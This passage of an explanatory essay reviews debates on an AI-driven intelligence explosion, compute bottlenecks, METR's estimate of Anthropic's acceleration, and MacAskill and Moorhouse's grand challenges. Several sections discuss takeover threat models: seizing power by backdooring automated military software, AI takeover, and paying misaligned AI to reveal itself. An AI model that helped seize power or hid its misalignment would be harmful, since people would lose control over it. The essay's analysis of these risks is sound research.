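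Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this and got two opposite answers. In their baseline model, research labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so progress could accelerate on existing hardware. Their alternative model assumes that experiments need more computing power as the largest models grow. It puts the elasticity of substitution at about zero, which means that extra researchers don't help without extra chips. In this model, progress is limited by the number of large experiments that researchers can run. That number would stop growing in a software explosion, even though experiments would stop needing more computing power because training runs would stop growing. The data on wages and research computing are too thin to settle which model is right.

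People could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. A more efficient AI does more work with the same chips, while a more capable AI can do tasks that only people could do before. If people must do a tenth of the tasks and no task can replace any other, even unlimited AI labour would raise output only tenfold, as all the human researchers moved to that tenth. Cutting the share to a twentieth would raise the limit to twentyfold. A software explosion therefore needs AI that keeps taking over new tasks, not just more copies of the same AI. The model leaves out shortages of computing power, so it can't show that increasingly capable AI would be enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a shortage of training data as another possible bottleneck.

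Another objection is that many of the best algorithms bring large gains only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by a University of Chicago team that found the largest past advances took a great deal of computing power to develop and validate. AI researchers with small experiment budgets might miss such advances. Past progress might also overstate what better algorithms can do on fixed hardware, because the training runs that used them kept getting bigger.

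Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. In an example with made-up numbers, a company triples its training computation in a year. The old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much computation as the new ones to match the new model, but 2.5 times as much at the previous year's scale.

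That correction matters because r is close to 1. Since r compares the growth rate of efficiency with that of research input, replacing 3.3 with 2.5 would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, and the real correction could be much smaller. He asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to calculate it.

### What did the speed-up of 2026 show?

The best evidence on the software loop so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current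 acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it within a year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works backwards from the estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment.) Overall progress depends on training computation as well as algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find more quickly, which brings Cotra's guess for the current speedup in labour to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report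 a factor of 12. So a roughly tenfold gain in labour has produced a twofold gain in progress, which suggests that a shortage of experiments is already limiting progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that this extra computing power caused part of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* computation did not explain the acceleration, but that claim doesn't cover research computation. Tadepalli infers the increase in research computation from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it directly. If the increase happened, it also weakens Davidson's argument that labour accelerated and got results without extra computing power.

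In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's show a similar jump only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this explanation some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

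But OpenAI seems to have sped up again since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning comes after this stage, so the late arrival of reasoning training can't easily explain the change. Bigger training runs might explain some of it, and we can't tell from the loss figures alone how much of the work AI did.

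Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. This makes the software loop look more important, because that loop would automate algorithmic research. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the concern that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the software loop.

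None of this establishes that r is above 1. If research input starts to grow twice as fast, progress will eventually run about twice as fast whether r is 0.5 or 2. Input can grow faster for a while because AI is taking over more of the work, but that ends once AI does all of it. An explosion depends on whether progress would keep accelerating after that point without more chips. Davidson therefore treats METR's finding as strong evidence that full automation is near but only moderate evidence for an explosion. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if progress doesn't accelerate further, so a doubling could happen with or without an explosion.

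Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold based on speed, which is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

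## Which challenges would follow, and can they be left to later AI systems?

Faster discovery matters to MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly because of the grand challenges it would raise. A footnote in their paper defines a grand challenge as a development for which the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. On this scale, the future would be worth zero if humanity went painlessly extinct today, and 100 percent if everyone were perfectly moral and worked together for the best outcome.

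This is a low bar. Suppose a new technology might let a dictatorship permanently seize and waste 1 percent of all resources, in a future that would otherwise be close to the best possible. If good policy could remove a one-in-ten chance of that happening, the technology would just qualify. Nobody can measure the value of the future to one part in a thousand, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't try to for the items on their list. The definition mostly explains why the list is so long.

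The concept of a grand challenge is broader than existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Losing 1 percent of all resources wouldn't do that. Strictly speaking, neither would a worldwide totalitarian regime that a revolution had even a very small chance of overthrowing, because some of the potential would remain. Both are grand challenges, because that broader definition counts probabilities and partial losses. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply the same definition to that period alone.

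### The list

The paper groups the challenges under ten headings. AI takeover comes first but gets little space. Next come highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens, much larger nuclear arsenals and beetle-sized drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly drone for each person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. (They mistakenly halve the volume of a drone, but at the correct volume the drones would still only about fill the hangar.) Defences can be dangerous too. A country with a truly effective missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and a leading power that expected its rivals to build one might attack while it still had the advantage.

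Value lock-in covers ways to make a regime or a belief permanent. Human supporters can change their minds, but a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model. Competitive pressures include races that reward whoever takes the most shortcuts on safety, and blackmail by groups reckless enough to make their threats believable. Epistemic disruption is damage to people's ability to work out what is true. AI could argue persuasively for falsehoods, and people might respond by refusing to be persuaded even when it was right. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning overall. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent for a couple of months.

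The last heading is for developments nobody has imagined, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think most developments might be of this kind. The other four headings are power concentration, digital minds, space and abundance.

### Power without supporters

Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can desert a leader they have come to dislike. If AI systems that obey the dictator do these jobs, that check disappears. Automated forces could also make it easier to seize power. Someone who got control of their software, through a hidden backdoor or a cyberattack, would control the army without having to win over any officers. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a leading company might be able to build its own army during an industrial explosion.

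One country could also come to dominate without a coup or a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example of an economy whose growth keeps accelerating, so that its size at time *t* is e^(t²). Two countries follow this curve, but one is a period ahead. When the second country is at *t* = 1, the first country's economy is about 20 times as large, and at *t* = 2 it is about 150 times as large. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. The example assumes that the second country can't catch up by copying the first, and that growth keeps accelerating. The evidence on the feedback loops doesn't settle the second assumption.

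### Digital minds

Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so companies will probably build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them can suffer. Customers want companions and assistants that seem human, so companies have a reason to build AI that acts as if it has feelings, whether or not it does. They also have a reason to train AI to deny being sentient, or to say it prefers serving people, because moral claims by their products would be inconvenient. An AI's statements about its own feelings are therefore poor evidence either way.

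MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could go badly wrong by caring too little about AI systems or by caring in the wrong way. They compare the first mistake to factory farming, where breeders have selected chickens for fast growth and the birds have no say. An example of the second is giving each copy of an AI a vote, which would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Familiar rights may also need redesigning. An operator can restore a deleted AI from a saved copy, so a right to leave bad conditions would offer little protection unless operators were also banned from reloading copies that had objected to it.

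Giving AIs rights could also either raise or lower the risk of takeover. An AI that can own property and make contracts could pursue its goals openly, so it would have less reason to deceive anyone. But it would also start with more power if it did turn against people. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't resolve this, and say the most important work for now is research into which rights would be desirable.

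### Claims in space

Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's output, and materials that are scarce here are far more abundant elsewhere in the solar system. The first country or company to build self-expanding industry in space might therefore outgrow all others without attacking them or making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, whose territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons. That land still makes Russia powerful, even though its government has changed radically since then.

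Claims on other stars might last even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light would take less energy than the sun puts out in a minute. They also suspect that settled star systems would be easy to defend, partly because a cloud of dust would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. If so, whoever settled a system first could keep it indefinitely.

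Settling other star systems is the most speculative part of the list. The energy figure leaves out the energy needed to slow down on arrival, and nobody has built a one-kilogram machine that can start a civilisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard work on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage between stars. If latecomers could push the first settlers out, arriving first would matter much less. The case for worrying about resources within the solar system doesn't depend on such a machine being possible or on defenders having the advantage between stars.

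### Abundance

Abundance is on the list because people could fail to achieve it, or achieve it only for a few. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of technological progress would more than double average incomes, and AI and robot labour could raise them much further. Wealth also tends to make societies safer. Richer countries spend more on safety and are less likely to go to war, and people with more to lose will pay more to avoid a catastrophe.

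AI could also allow countries to make deals that they can't make today. Most major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but they can't easily check whether others are complying with a ban. Surveillance that reveals only violations would help, as would AI negotiators that could see both sides' secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything but the result.

### Why not wait for aligned superintelligence?

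For some problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the all-or-nothing view that the work can wait for aligned superintelligence. Searching harder for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences until later, because both will probably arrive late in a technology explosion. But they still want a few people to become experts in both now, in case these technologies affect other challenges.

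But some problems would arrive too early to leave to later AI systems. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company, and would then control the superintelligence that others had hoped to ask for help. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because an AI-driven takeover is easier when the AI is helping people who already have some power.

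Some opportunities would also disappear. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last significant agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion starts may still be in charge when it ends.

Early work could also affect how AI helps with the problems that remain. Collecting good data on a problem could let AI help with it sooner. Changing procurement and privacy rules could let officials use AI that the public already has. Decisions about an AI's character affect whether it flatters or challenges a politician, and decisions about access affect whether anyone outside a few companies gets its advice. Other early work aims to delay a problem. For example, a temporary ban on sending probes to other stars would give people time to think about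 settlement with AI's help.

In a comment on *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, Yarrow Bouchard objected to starting this work now. If AI makes progress ten times faster, space governance work that would take ten years before it arrives would take one year afterwards, so it could wait. If people couldn't trust AI to help with that work, they would have an alignment or capability problem, and should work on that instead. Bouchard made an exception for the moral status of AI, since AI systems could suffer during the year of waiting.

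The calculation works for research and drafting, but a treaty also needs countries to agree to it, and a country that is about to own the asteroids has little reason to sign. In a related reply, Jordan Stone argued that an AI might be aligned only with its owner, and that whoever already controlled launch sites or the lunar poles would keep that advantage. Bouchard answered that if AI locks in existing inequalities, it will lock in authoritarianism and class divisions too, and nobody can fix all of those in ten years. That is a good argument against trying to perfect the world first, but a weaker one against an agreement on space, where most of the valuable claims don't exist yet.

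### A guaranteed fifth, or a one-in-five chance of everything

The argument about closing opportunities depends most on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a veil of ignorance, the period before anyone knows who will have power after an intelligence explosion. They suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. They argue that both should want this because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of all of them. The two countries would need to agree before the race ends, because the winner would have no reason to agree afterward.

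On average, the two options give the same share. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent between them, so the argument works only if governments are risk-averse, meaning that the first fifth of the resources is worth more to them than the last. Most people feel this way about money. American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis set a standard measure of risk aversion at 1.4. Someone with that level of risk aversion, who would still have 1 percent after losing the race, would prefer any guaranteed share above about 1.6 percent to racing.

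But a national leader who wanted to dominate the world, or spread an ideology as far as possible, might value the last fifth as much as the first and prefer to race. Overconfidence is another obstacle. If one side puts its chances of winning at 80 percent and the other puts its own at 40, their estimates add up to 120 percent, and no split can give both what they expect. They might still agree to one because they are averse to risk, or because racing is dangerous and expensive.

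Enforcement is the harder problem, because the loser would be relying on a promise from a rival with overwhelming power. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible, and hope that AI could help, for example by running each side's automated military so that it verifiably couldn't break the treaty. But that technology would have to be ready, and both sides would have to trust it, before the outcome of the race was clear. The argument is stronger within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, and they already have courts and laws to build on.

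### What they would do now

Most of the proposals aim to improve decisions in general, because that would help even with problems nobody has foreseen. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build AI tools for checking claims, forecasting and giving policy advice before people urgently need them. They also want governments to let civil servants use the best models, and they want democracies to spread data centres and chip supply chains among themselves. Machine-learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, though they would have to act before AI can replace them.

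MacAskill and Moorhouse also want AI companies to decide in advance how their models should behave in rare but important situations. For instance, a company might tell an AI to obey both the US Constitution and the President. It would then have to decide how sure the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before refusing it. In a February 2026 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill called AI character one of the most neglected ways to influence the future. According to the episode's summary, this work is reactive and understaffed at most companies, and Google DeepMind reportedly had no team dedicated to it. MacAskill also expects AI welfare to become a mainstream subject within five years, according to the summary, although almost nobody was taking it seriously.

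Another proposal is to agree on a trigger point that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, each advance might seem too small to act on. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company said it had met in November 2026, is similar in some ways. But it is one company's policy, and Anthropic itself decides when the threshold has been met.

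For space, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. They also suggest requiring broad international consent before missions leave the solar system. They thought major new agreements on space were likely by about 2027, based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. If they were right about the date, little time is left to influence the wording of those agreements.

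MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest three ways to slow an intelligence explosion. The leading country could build a large enough lead that it could act cautiously, governments could require safety testing, or developers could speed up algorithmic progress now so that less is left to discover later. The first idea conflicts with their wish to spread power widely, unless the leader makes a credible promise to share. The third would probably achieve little if the estimates in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* are right. Software may have twelve orders of magnitude left to improve, and an extra year of progress at the pace the paper assumes would use up about half an order of magnitude.

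### How readers responded

Most easily found responses are blog posts, forum comments and podcasts by people in or near effective altruism and AI safety, and none is a review in an academic journal. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* in November 2025, called the paper "thoughtful, cogent, and persuasive" and gave a 60 percent chance of a century's growth within a single decade at some point in the next few decades. The blogger disclosed hoping to get a job at Forethought, and Stone, who defended work on space governance in the comments, had also applied there. Such responses are poor evidence that the paper persuaded people who weren't already sympathetic, though the writers' sympathies and job hopes don't make their arguments any worse.

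Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, left the most detailed criticism under MacAskill and Moorhouse's announcement of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. Colbourn argued that nobody has shown superintelligence can be aligned even in principle, so AI takeover is the default outcome and outweighs every other challenge the paper lists. The other challenges, he wrote, "don't materialise" unless people stay in control. In his view, the only practical solution is a global moratorium, yet the words "pause" and "moratorium" appear nowhere in the paper.

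Moorhouse replied that even a danger that would ruin everything else doesn't deserve all the effort. A car crash on the way to a wedding would make the other preparations pointless, but couples don't spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn answered that car crashes are unlikely, and that a better comparison would be the bride or groom joining a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list considered a death trap.

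Moorhouse also quantified the disagreement. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60 percent and another at 1 percent. Work on the other challenges is useful only if there is no takeover, so the first person should value it 40/99, or about 0.4, times as much as the second does, which is still substantial. At Colbourn's own estimate of about 90 percent, the ratio falls to 0.1.

These figures understate how differently the two people should set priorities. The first person also values work on takeover 60 times as much as the second does. If both kinds of work are equally tractable, as Moorhouse assumed, the first should favor takeover work by 1.5 to 1, and the second should favor the other work by 99 to 1. But even if the chance of takeover were 90 percent, the other work would be worth a ninth as much as work on takeover. To justify a single priority, Colbourn must also claim that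 the only way to prevent takeover is not to build superintelligence. In that case, most of the paper's other preparations would be unnecessary.

Moorhouse didn't accept that, and thought people would more likely than not avoid a full takeover. But he conceded that "perhaps we should have emphasised more that pausing is an option". He also agreed that it would be reckless to bring an intelligence explosion forward if doing so accidentally made a software explosion come sooner or more likely to happen.

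A halt wouldn't necessarily remove the other challenges. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last a long time, and argues that people would need to work on other problems during it even if they solved alignment quickly. One concern is that an aligned superintelligence could concentrate power. MacAskill and Moorhouse share this concern, and differ from the agreement's supporters mainly over how much time people should insist on having.

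### How MacAskill's views have developed

MacAskill has since been more explicit about slowing an intelligence explosion. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes his response to a 2025 book that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. He puts the risk of AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 percent and favours trying many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow the explosion.

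He has also made a stronger case for looking beyond survival. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, but the future would then be only 10 percent as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 2 percent of the best possible value (20 percent of 10 percent). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72 percent, or 36 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the chance of survival. If that chance is 10 percent, which is roughly Colbourn's view, either change would add 9 percent. The calculation also leaves out how hard each change would be to achieve. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accepts that the case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take, and describes its own suggestions as only potential actions for now.

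In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill applied the reasoning about guaranteed shares to AI itself. If a misaligned AI had a 50 percent chance of taking over a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, and valued every dollar equally, nobody could buy it off for less than 500 trillion. A risk-averse AI might settle for far less, so MacAskill wants developers to train AI to be risk-averse, pay it for its work and offer it rewards for revealing that it is misaligned. Enforcement is a problem here too, since an AI can't sue a company that breaks its promise. It also can't easily tell a real offer from a test. MacAskill suggests that independent institutions could hold the money, and that companies could adopt a phrase they commit never to use deceptively.

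He still favours spreading power widely, but he has also explored how a group of mostly democratic countries might build superintelligence together. He told Wiblin that there is "a huge tension" between the two, because such a project would itself concentrate power. He argues that the likely alternative is a project run by the United States alone, and that five democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 1 in 400. But the chances wouldn't be independent, because the same technology would tempt leaders in all five countries at the same time.
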